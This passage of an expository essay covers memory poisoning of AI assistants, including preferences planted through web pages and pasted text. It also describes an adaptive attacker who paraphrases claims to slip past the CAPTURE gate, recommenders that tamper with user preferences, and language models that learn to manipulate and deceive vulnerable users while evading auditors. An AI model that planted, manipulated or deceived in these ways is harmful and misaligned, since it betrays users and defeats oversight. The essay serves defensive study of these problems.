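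*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) points out that all four cases can look the same within a single turn. Existing systems mostly assume the answer. Personalization software tends to accept every new statement as true, so anyone who can write to the record can steer it. Security software treats anything from outside as untrusted, so it also rejects real changes that arrive that way.

A change in a user's behavior can be ambiguous even when nobody is attacking. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) considers a reader who has rated books in one category highly and then rates another 3 or lower. She may have lost interest in the category or just disliked that book. Jiang and colleagues found that a sudden burst of activity on social media can reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest. The user's later behavior may settle the question, but the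 assistant often has to respond before then.

### A limit on simple rules

An assistant can easily check how long ago it last saw support for the preference that a new claim contradicts, and which channel the claim came through, such as the user's own messages, a shared file, a web page or a tool's output. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on every rule that relies only on these two facts.

Let A be the share of planted claims that a rule accepts, and R the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Against an attacker who imitates genuine changes as closely as possible:

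A + R ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much the attacker's best imitation still differs from genuine changes in timing and source. It is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the share of genuine changes and the share of planted claims that fall into any set of timings and sources. It is 0 if the two have identical patterns and 1 if their patterns never overlap.

A rule accepts some combinations of timing and source and rejects others. It therefore accepts a share 1 − R of the genuine changes and a share A of the planted ones. The difference between these shares can't exceed δ, so 1 − R − A ≤ δ. Rearranging this inequality proves the formula.

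If δ is 0.2, the share of planted changes a rule accepts and the share of genuine changes it rejects must add up to at least 80%. A rule that accepts only 10% of planted changes therefore has to reject at least 70% of genuine ones.

Ignoring timing, suppose that 70% of genuine changes arrive in the user's own messages and 30% in documents. An attacker who gets users to paste in planted text might split the plants evenly between the two, which makes δ 0.2. A rule that trusts only the user's messages would accept 50% of the plants and reject 30% of the genuine changes, exactly matching the limit. To accept only 10% of the plants, it would also have to reject at random four out of five changes that arrive in the user's messages, and it would then lose 86% of the genuine changes. The formula gives only a minimum, so a stricter rule can lose more genuine changes than the formula predicts.

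The result depends on how a genuine change is defined and what attackers can do. A change counts as genuine only if the user's preference really changed, she expressed the change or confirmed it later, and a fully informed assistant would have updated its memory in response. Hossain and colleagues assume that attackers can read the conversation with its times and source labels, know how the defence works, and can choose their wording, their timing and which compromised document or tool to use. Attackers can't log in as the user, read the assistant's private memory or tamper with the user's answer to a question. They also assume that the attack doesn't alter the pattern of genuine changes.

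The researchers then estimated the distance, δ, for the attacks in their own benchmark. They paired 480 episodes that contained a planted claim with 480 that contained a genuine change on the same topic at the same point in the conversation. The estimate was 0.335, so the two error rates had to total at least 66.5%. A source filter, which accepts claims from the user's messages and rejects the rest, accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. These rates also total about 66.5%, so on this data no adjustment based on source and broad time bands could have reduced one error rate without increasing the other at least as much. An attacker who imitated genuine changes more closely would lower δ and raise the minimum total error.

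### What the history adds

An assistant that reads more of the history can do better. Two contradictions might arrive through the same channel, each ten days after the last support for the old preference, but one might follow several conversations about beaches while nothing in the history leads up to the other. It also matters whether the user has recently revised the same preference or has gone back and forth on it before.

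Extra information can't raise the lowest achievable error, because a rule can ignore it. It lowers that error if, among claims with the same timing and source, some histories point to a real change of mind and others to a planted one. Hossain and colleagues sorted their claims into 32 groups by time band and source, and found clear signs of both kinds of history in 12. A separate classifier that read the whole history made errors totalling about 33%, half the source filter's total.

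The improvement is guaranteed only against an attacker whose methods stay fixed. An attacker who knows that the assistant reads the history can wait for a week when the woman has been asking about beaches.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the woman gives the assistant information that the timing and source don't contain. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is planted, κ the cost of interrupting her, and ε the probability that her answer is wrong or that the assistant misunderstands it. If the assistant follows whatever answer it gets, it should ask when:

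min(p, 1 − p) > κ + ε

The left side is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong. If the assistant is 95% sure that a claim is genuine, a question could remove at most a 5% chance of error and probably isn't worth asking. If it is 60% sure, a question could remove up to a 40% chance of error.

In the benchmark, delaying an answer by one turn reduced usefulness by 0.094 on a normalized scale, and 8% of the simulated users' answers were wrong. If both numbers could be used directly in the formula, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is between 17.4% and 82.6%. Hossain and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because a loss of usefulness may not convert directly into a probability of error.

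The formula treats accepting a planted preference and rejecting a genuine change as equally bad, although users are less likely to notice the first mistake. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested a preference for short answers planted by one line in a web page. The Gemini and DeepSeek models acted on it almost every time, while two other models ignored it. Once stored, the preference led models to leave out critical information, mostly without telling the user, whether the user had stated it or someone had planted it. When a false entry could do that much harm, the assistant should ask the user even if it only slightly suspects that the preference was planted.

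### Six ways to handle one sentence

In CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a small language model first turns each message or document into a short record of what it claims about the user, where the claim applies, whether it sounds permanent, and where it came from. About seven in ten events contain no preference, so the researchers also trained the model to record nothing when it finds none. A second component, the gate, compares the record with the user's history and chooses among six actions, rather than only accepting or rejecting the claim.

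For the sentence about beach resorts, each action could be right in different circumstances:

| Action | When it would fit | What the memory holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | She was joking about a miserable weekend | The entry about quiet inland hotels, unchanged |
| Add | The old entry covers only winter breaks, and she means summer | Both entries |
| Narrow | She wants beach resorts only when her nieces come along | Inland hotels in general, beach resorts with the nieces |
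| Revise | She has said the same in two separate conversations | Beach resorts in place of inland hotels |
| Quarantine | The sentence came from a document of uncertain origin | The old entry, with the new claim set aside |
| Ask | She typed it while planning a trip with her sister, and it could mean several things | Whatever her answer supports |

Quarantine lets the assistant postpone the decision without acting on the claim in the meantime. CAPTURE stores a quarantined claim where the model that writes answers can't retrieve it. The claim's weight decays as exp(−0.135 × days), falling to 15% of its original value after 14 days, when the system deletes the claim. If other evidence supports the claim before then, it becomes an ordinary memory entry. Quarantined evidence doesn't count, so a second dubious document can't be used to support the first one's claim.

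Whether an assistant adds a new memory entry or revises the old one matters because an outdated entry can still affect answers. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents whose users had completely reversed their preferences. An agent whose memory only added new entries succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The first agent kept retrieving the old entries because they were still on the topic of the question.

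Using the latest mention doesn't reliably solve this, because people also mention preferences they no longer have. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from visual learning to reading and later remarks that "visual" is no longer current. Moving this kind of remark closer to the question made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, give the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it.

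CAPTURE overwrites a lasting preference only after two messages from the user in separate sessions, or three within one session, and the gate must be highly confident in each. Entries also fade at different rates. After nine days without new support, the basic formula leaves lasting preferences with 91% of their original weight, entries about a particular context with 41% and passing goals with 1%. A learned adjustment then changes these weights to suit the history.

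The gate triggers a question when its probabilities are spread widely across the six actions. The researchers set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. Using the spread doesn't quite match the formula for when to ask, since the probabilities may be split between narrowing and revising an entry even when there is no doubt that the user wrote the sentence.

### How well it works

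To test the system, Hossain and colleagues built D-PREFGUARD, a benchmark of 2,400 simulated episodes, each with 12 to 20 turns. The episodes are split equally into five groups. In one, the user's preferences stay the same. Another contains genuine changes, which may be abrupt, gradual, recurring or limited to one context. A third contains harmless ambiguity, such as sarcasm and typos, a fourth contains planted claims, and the last contains conflicts between what the user wants and what is safe. The researchers kept 480 episodes from 96 simulated users for the final test and had a different family of language models write them.

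| Memory system | Plants that changed an answer | Plants by an adaptive attacker | Genuine changes followed | Ambiguous remarks wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% | 8.9% |
| Neural network trained on the same examples | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Replacing old entries with new ones | 34.8% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
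| Recency-based memory | 51.6% | Not tested | 85.7% | 41.2% |

Recency-based memory followed slightly more genuine changes than CAPTURE did, but more than half of the planted preferences affected its answers. The source filter stopped many more plants but missed about a quarter of the genuine changes. It also stored almost a fifth of the ambiguous remarks, because sarcasm and typos come from the user. Before the attacker adapted, CAPTURE beat the filter on every measure in the table.

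These percentages come from only 132 genuine changes and 192 planting attempts. The benchmark is synthetic, and the program that structured it also structured the examples CAPTURE learned from. The neural network in the table learned from the same examples and came close to CAPTURE's results with a simpler memory, so most of the improvement over the simpler rules seems to come from training on examples labelled with the right action.

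Source information still mattered, since removing it from CAPTURE raised the success rate of plants by 14 percentage points. Removing the gate raised it by 22 points. When CAPTURE couldn't ask questions, it let plants through 5 points more often and followed genuine changes 3.6 points less often.

The gate was also much better at recognizing preferences that depend on context. When a user began to want different things in different settings, CAPTURE narrowed the old entry in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for the system that replaced old entries with new ones. A narrower entry is useful only if the assistant applies it in the right situations. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by pairing a situation in which a preference should guide the answer with one in which it shouldn't, so an assistant that always follows the preference scores no better than one that always ignores it.

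### Attackers who adapt

The 11.5% comes from attacks that the benchmark's program wrote without tailoring them to CAPTURE. Twelve outside testers knew only that they were attacking a personalized memory system, but their 240 attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the source filter.

Hossain and colleagues then gave an attacker a copy of CAPTURE's trained model. For each planted claim, the attacker generated 32 paraphrases, ran them through the copy, and sent the one the gate seemed most likely to accept. The attacker couldn't see the real assistant's memory, so it simulated what that memory might contain.

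This more than doubled the attack success rate against CAPTURE, to 24.7%, and erased its security lead. The rate against the source filter rose only from 20.0% to 22.1%, since new wording doesn't change where a claim came from. The 2.6-point difference could be due to chance. CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes of mind, 83.5% against 74.1%, so the reason to prefer it under adaptive attack is that it follows the user better.

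A third party can also succeed by planting a preference gradually. About a fifth of the successful plants in the ordinary test repeated a small shift over many turns, and a person's real tastes can change the same way. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

### Text the user pastes in

The source filter's results depended heavily on how the planted claim arrived. It let through 4.8% of claims hidden in documents or web pages, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. But when the user pasted a passage from an attacker's document into the chat, the filter let through 43.6%, because the passage arrived in a message from the user. CAPTURE let through 17.5%, and pasted text accounted for about half of the planted claims that got past it. The adaptive attacker raised CAPTURE's figure to 38.1%.

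Part of the problem is that the label "user's own messages" covers both what she typed and what she pasted. The limit on simple rules applies to rules that rely only on such broad labels. If the app recorded pasted text separately, the assistant would have another way to tell the two kinds of claim apart. Pasting alone wouldn't prove that a claim was planted, since people also paste their own notes.

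### Real histories with added attacks

Simulated users may change their minds more tidily than real people do, so Hossain and colleagues had 40 people use an assistant without personalization for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. At the end of each session, participants labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, limited to a context or incorrect. The researchers later inserted six attacks into each person's history and replayed it to every memory system.

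The planted claims succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE, 15% against the source filter and 43% against recency-based memory. With 40 people, the difference between the first two rates is too small to show which method resists planted claims better. The two methods differed more in answer quality. Judges preferred CAPTURE's answers to a memoryless assistant's 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the source filter's.

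The replay shows that the method can handle preferences that real people expressed, but it doesn't test natural attacks, since the researchers wrote the ones it used. It also makes any system that asks questions look better than it would with real users. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question, it got a perfect answer from the participant's stored label, while a real user might be busy, misunderstand the question or click whatever closes it.

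### Changes the user never states

An assistant that resists false changes can also end up keeping preferences its user has outgrown. CAPTURE counts a change as genuine only if the user expresses or confirms it, which leaves out many of these cases. For example, a user may mention a new job without listing the preferences it has changed.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on such unstated changes. In one case, a user who likes to explore questions through Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but she tells the assistant only about the job. Later she asks for advice on whether respect matters more than being liked. An assistant that starts a Socratic discussion has remembered her stated preference but missed the change.

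The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. A program first decides how a user's preferences change and which life events cause the changes, then generates matching conversations, so the researchers know the intended answer. Each question offers five responses. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference.

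The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores understate how well the models update, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversations. That selection can push scores below chance even when a preference hasn't changed. On average, models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

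A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of the problem. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers removed everything except the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Without that sentence, the models often failed to infer the change even though they had all the relevant evidence. People found this inference easier. Given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, at least two of three panelists picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions.

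Searching the history doesn't help much, because a message about becoming a chief executive may not mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with the search results. A model using Mem0, which writes memories as conversations arrive, did about as well as the same model given the full history.

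Hossain and colleagues also ran their memory systems on HorizonBench, which contains no attacks. On their measure of how well a system revised its beliefs, recency-based memory scored 0.79, CAPTURE 0.78 and the source filter 0.57. In this test CAPTURE couldn't ask questions, so it quarantined the claims it would have asked about.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), a commentary on a study of nine models and 27,720 test items, reports an even larger gap between stated and implied changes. By its account, the models were almost always right when users stated a change, but right only 2.2 to 13.3% of the time when a life event implied it. People scored 93.3%. Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised the models' accuracy by 52 points, but they then began to override preferences that users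 had stated. An AI model writes Barlark's articles, and this one gives little detail about the method, so its second-hand figures deserve less weight than those from HorizonBench.

Overriding a user's stated preferences is a serious risk because most life events don't change them. To make HorizonBench realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do, then rated six preferences before the event and about two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of 470 events, even though participants had picked the six preferences they thought most likely to be affected. Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation in how people answer surveys.

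An assistant that rewrote its user model after every life event would therefore be wrong most of the time. If the woman mentions that she has had a baby, the assistant has good reason to ask whether she still wants the same kind of holiday, but it shouldn't silently replace quiet inland hotels with family resorts.

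## When content changes the user's own preferences

A stored preference can be correct and still have come from someone else. Suppose that in May, the woman who looked up the resort for her sister had no wish to go there herself. Her assistant kept including it in its travel suggestions all summer, and by September the photographs of the cliffs had made her want to go. An entry saying she wants to visit the resort would have been false in May but true by September.

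An *induced preference* is one that the user really holds but acquired through someone else's influence. The assistant can't detect it by asking her, because she will confirm it as her own, whereas she would reject a planted preference.

An assistant that keeps learning can strengthen a preference it helped to create. For example, it shows a user a coastal resort, and she starts to like it and opens the next link. The assistant then records a stronger interest in the coast and shows her more of it. The user model stays accurate throughout, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the assistant's part in the change.

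### How taste drifts toward what is shown

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe this loop with a short equation. They represent a person's taste as an arrow p and each item as an arrow q, all of length 1. The product p · q, called the affinity, runs from −1 to 1 and gives how much she likes the item. After she sees it, her taste becomes:

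p′ = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how far one item can shift the user's preferences. They move toward an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, by an amount that depends on how strongly she feels about it.

Take two kinds of holiday, coast and mountains, with arrows at right angles. The woman starts with an affinity of 0.30 for the coast and 0.95 for the mountains, and η is 0.2 (all invented values). One coastal suggestion adds 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 to the coast, making 0.36, and rescaling gives 0.35 for the coast and 0.94 for the mountains. If the assistant suggests only the coast, she continues like this:

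| Coastal suggestions seen | Affinity for the coast | Affinity for the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

After seven suggestions she prefers the coast, although nobody has criticized mountains. Because the arrow has a fixed length, she can only come to like the coast more by liking mountains less, whereas a real person might come to like both. If she had begun with a slight dislike of the coast, the same suggestions would have deepened it.

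In Dean and Morgenstern's model, pleasing people is almost trivially easy. A recommender can keep repeating any item the user likes even slightly, and her ratings will climb toward the maximum. High ratings after a few months therefore don't show that the recommender found out what she liked. They also describe "mode collapse", in which people who began with different tastes converge on whichever available item was nearest. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) similarly finds that algorithms that push certain items aggressively narrow modelled users' preferences.

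A recommender could instead try to leave her taste where it started. Showing her only the closest available item would shift her taste toward that item. A random mix can work if her taste lies between several items and the proportions make their effects on her taste cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee for this method assumes that people become less impressionable over time. The system also needs to know her original taste, but it has to learn this by showing her items that may change it. The equation also leaves out boredom, which would move her taste away from what she is shown.

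### What a system gains by changing its users

A system trained for long-run engagement can benefit from this drift, because some users are easier to satisfy than others. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions.

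Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. A recommender that learns from one click at a time never observes that today's article made tomorrow's reader more predictable, so it can't learn to make readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when such incentives stop being hidden. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. It loses half a point now by cooperating and gains a full point in the next round, but the researchers trained it to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate.

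Agents trained in the ordinary way passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although the scoring rule hadn't changed. Copies that happened to cooperate were better placed in later rounds, so the selection kept them. Even without that selection, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

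They found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic and users who saw things they disliked came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows how much a training method can add to it but is little evidence about real readers. Their remedy, context swapping, rotates copies of the recommender among separate groups of users so that no copy benefits from changes it caused. It worked in the small tests but failed in the simulated news service.

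A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most returning users is selecting in much the same way. It could end up with the version that changes people most, even if no one wanted that.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. They say a recommender exploits *user tampering* if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what people like.

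In one simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, a simplified version of an effect found in some studies of social media.

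With these numbers, showing only left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if the user's preferences didn't change. Suppose the recommender first shows seven right-wing posts, which get 0.7 clicks and raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts to 60% (an invented figure). The other 23 posts then get 13.8 clicks, for a total of 14.5. Showing the seven right-wing posts first increases total clicks whenever it raises that chance above about 49%.

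The recommender learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing left-wing posts, which the users now agreed with more strongly. It swapped the two kinds of posts for right-wing users. It didn't try to polarize the centrist user, since the simulation gave it no way to do so. The same phases appeared with four users who weren't included in training.

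But the system gained little from tampering. A crude rule that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most-clicked one earned similar rewards. Even so, when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system kept learning to tamper. Developers therefore can't assume that a system won't tamper with users' preferences just because a harmless strategy would do about as well.

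### Estimating and penalizing the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences before anyone deploys it. The method starts from logs of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items people chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. A choice model like the logit formula described earlier turns that estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the ones people made.

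The researchers tested a new recommender on a simulated user. At each step, the recommender picked a list, and the researchers sampled her choice from the network's prediction, then added the list and the choice to her history. They repeated the simulation many times to forecast how her preferences would change.

They then compare the forecast with changes they consider safe. They value the items a user would choose under the new recommender by three sets of preferences: those she would have by then, those she had initially, and those she would have developed with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. In the coastal example, the resort is worth 0.75 to the woman after seven suggestions but was worth only 0.30 to her at the start, and the gap of 0.45 counts against the recommender. Penalized training gives all three values equal weight in the system's reward, so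 the system gains less from content a user likes only because the system changed her preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, some of whose possible preferences made them more predictable and therefore more rewarding. These are the cumulative values when the researchers knew exactly how the users' preferences changed:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural shifts | Total |
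|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run engagement, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the content it showed was worth nothing to users by their original tastes. Even the recommender that looked only one choice ahead changed users' preferences considerably, so removing the ability to plan doesn't remove the influence. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on engagement as slight, but it cut the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%, to below that of the unpenalized recommender that looked only one choice ahead. That loss would matter to a company paid by engagement.

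In practice nobody knows exactly how preferences change. When the researchers trained the long-run system entirely on the model they had learned from logs, the penalty still raised its true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two versions correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalized one, which was the more important one to catch, at 7.17, more than double its true value.

The comparison also depends on the baseline, and each candidate has problems. Using initial preferences makes every change suspect. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that kept using an outdated model of someone would serve them poorly if they had developed an interest in politics on their own. Initial preferences are also hard to identify, because earlier recommenders may have influenced the user for years before the logs begin. Carroll and colleagues suggest training another model to infer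 the user's initial preferences from later choices, though it can only go back as far as the records do.

The random recommender stands in for how her preferences would develop if she could see and digest all existing content, which nobody can observe. But a random draw depends on what people have published, so if resorts write most travel pages, random suggestions will be mostly resorts, and the "natural" baseline will already include the effect of their marketing.

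Any baseline will also count some good changes as bad. An assistant might introduce someone to a kind of music she comes to love, or give her a sound argument for changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues accept these errors and treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to look more closely. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) generalizes the problem. In its formal model, an AI system's actions can change the standard by which the person judges them, so the same outcome can be good by her old preferences and bad by her new ones. The model does not settle which preferences should count.

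### Experiments on people

In all of these simulations, researchers decided in advance how users would change. Experiments so far have produced mixed evidence on whether real people change this way.

The order in which people see content can quickly change how much they enjoy it. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), participants rated 50 comics from five series on a nine-point scale. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another group of 38 saw the same comics one series at a time. Average ratings for three of the five series were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher in the rotation group. People who seldom read comics rated every series higher in rotation, by up to 1.5 points, while daily readers gave higher ratings when they saw one series at a time. A single equation for how taste responds to repetition would therefore be wrong for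 either the infrequent or the daily readers. The sessions took less than half an hour, so the differences may come from tedium or contrast rather than lasting changes in taste.

The clearest evidence of a longer effect concerns political opinion. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, spent seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved toward conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to a passage quoted in a blog post about the study. Switching the other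 way had no comparable effect.

The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains the asymmetry by noting that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with. Opinions on current issues seem easier to change than political identity, at least within seven weeks.

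This asymmetry may explain an earlier null result. In a study with Meta during the 2020 election, turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's account of the X experiment. If a feed has already changed what people think and whom they follow, switching it off won't reveal that change. An assistant's memory could have the same lasting effect as a list of followed accounts, since it keeps shaping answers after the suggestions that produced it have stopped.

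Other null results are harder to explain this way. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and gave some people more partisan recommendations. This had little effect on attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The study is good evidence that such recommendations don't quickly change people's political views, but participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

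Recommendations can also be milder than what people choose for themselves. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of another YouTube study, as saying that someone who followed the site's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. That finding doesn't show whether the content people watched changed them.

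### More clicks without a change of taste

If people click more on something after a system shows it to them, it may be because they already liked it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

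Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content. It had rarely offered them any, so it had no clicks to indicate that they liked it. The campaign supplied those clicks, and the recommender adjusted. On this reading, these users already liked celebrity content. However, the platform recorded only behaviour, so some users may have acquired the taste during the campaign.

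People also change their behaviour on purpose to influence what they will see later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers gave participants different descriptions of how a system would learn their preferences, and the participants behaved differently during the listening session that followed. Someone might skip a song she still likes so that the system won't fill her playlist with it.

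If the woman starts opening pages about the coast after a summer of suggestions, she may have developed a new interest in it, or the suggestions may have revealed one she already had. She may also be clicking to teach the assistant something. Only the first case is an induced preference, but the log looks the same in all three.

### Third parties and training rewards

An assistant can learn to influence users with no advertiser involved. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

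That makes the behaviour hard to find. An auditor who read conversations with 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable ones. Manipulating a user into giving a thumbs up differs from changing her tastes, but in both cases the system gets its reward by influencing the user instead of improving its answers.

The resort and the training reward may encourage different changes in her preferences. The resort wants her to book a room there. A system trained for engagement benefits from whatever makes her easier to satisfy, which might be a narrow taste for cheap hotels that no advertiser paid to promote. Tracing the source of every page could expose the resort's part in a change, but it would not reveal the system's part if the pages were honest and only their order had been shaped by training.

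To separate the two, an experimenter could vary them independently among users who agreed to take part. With invented results, the share who want a coastal holiday after three months might be:

| What training rewards | Without the resort's promotion | With the resort's promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the request well | 20% | 26% |
| Long-run use | 29% | 41% |

Here the promotion alone adds 6 percentage points and the reward for long-run use alone adds 9. Together they add 21, so the other 6 points come from the combination, perhaps because the system learned that the resort's pictures keep people coming back. Filtering out the promotion would lower the share from 41% to 29%, and changing the reward would lower it to 26%.

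The X experiment compared only whole feeds, so it can't separate the influence of the people who wrote the posts from that of the algorithm, which determined how many people saw them. According to Nature Asia's summary of the content analysis, the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. The experiment doesn't show how far opinions would have moved if an algorithm trained for a different goal had ranked the same posts.

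## Which influenced preferences an assistant should honour

By September the woman wants to stay at the resort, and her assistant's suggestions helped to bring that about. An argument for putting the resort at the top of her list needs only two premises and a conclusion:

1. An assistant should serve what its user wants.
2. The user now wants what an advertisement taught her to want.
3. So the assistant should serve that want.

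Her preference is induced, not planted, so the second premise is true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to narrow the first premise, either by counting only some wants or by limiting what "serve" includes. An assistant could serve her preference by booking a room at her request, suggesting the resort when she only asked for ideas, or recording a taste for the coast that will shape its answers for years. She has made a choice only in the first case, so respect for her choices supports booking the room much more strongly than it supports the other two actions.

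### Which wants count

On the most permissive view, an assistant should honour a user's present preferences as they stand. This view rests mainly on opposition to paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, and as a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Most adults are autonomous in this basic sense, so the woman shouldn't have to show where her taste came from before anyone respects it.

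The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that no one would be autonomous if autonomy required people to create their desires out of nothing. People need only be able to assess their desires critically. Arrington's *Advertising and Behavior Control* examines techniques such as puffery and subliminal advertising and concludes that advertising does not intrinsically or frequently violate consumers' autonomy. This conclusion allows for exceptions, and an assistant that can tell when its user is tired or lonely might be one.

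This view seems to let a company change its customers' wishes and then cite the new wishes in its defence. Its supporters can reply that the influence may be wrong even though the resulting wish deserves respect. The assistant may have acted badly all summer, but refusing to book the room in September wouldn't undo that, and it would also take a decision away from her.

A stricter view counts only wants that a person endorses on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire, and when he does, he can say that a force other than his own made him take it. The party guest who hopes someone will remove the potato chips is a milder case. Frankfurt's test requires more than *endorsement* in the sense used so far, where a person can adopt a preference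 by acting on it, as in booking a room. The unwilling addict also acts on his desire when he buys the drug, but he doesn't endorse it on reflection.

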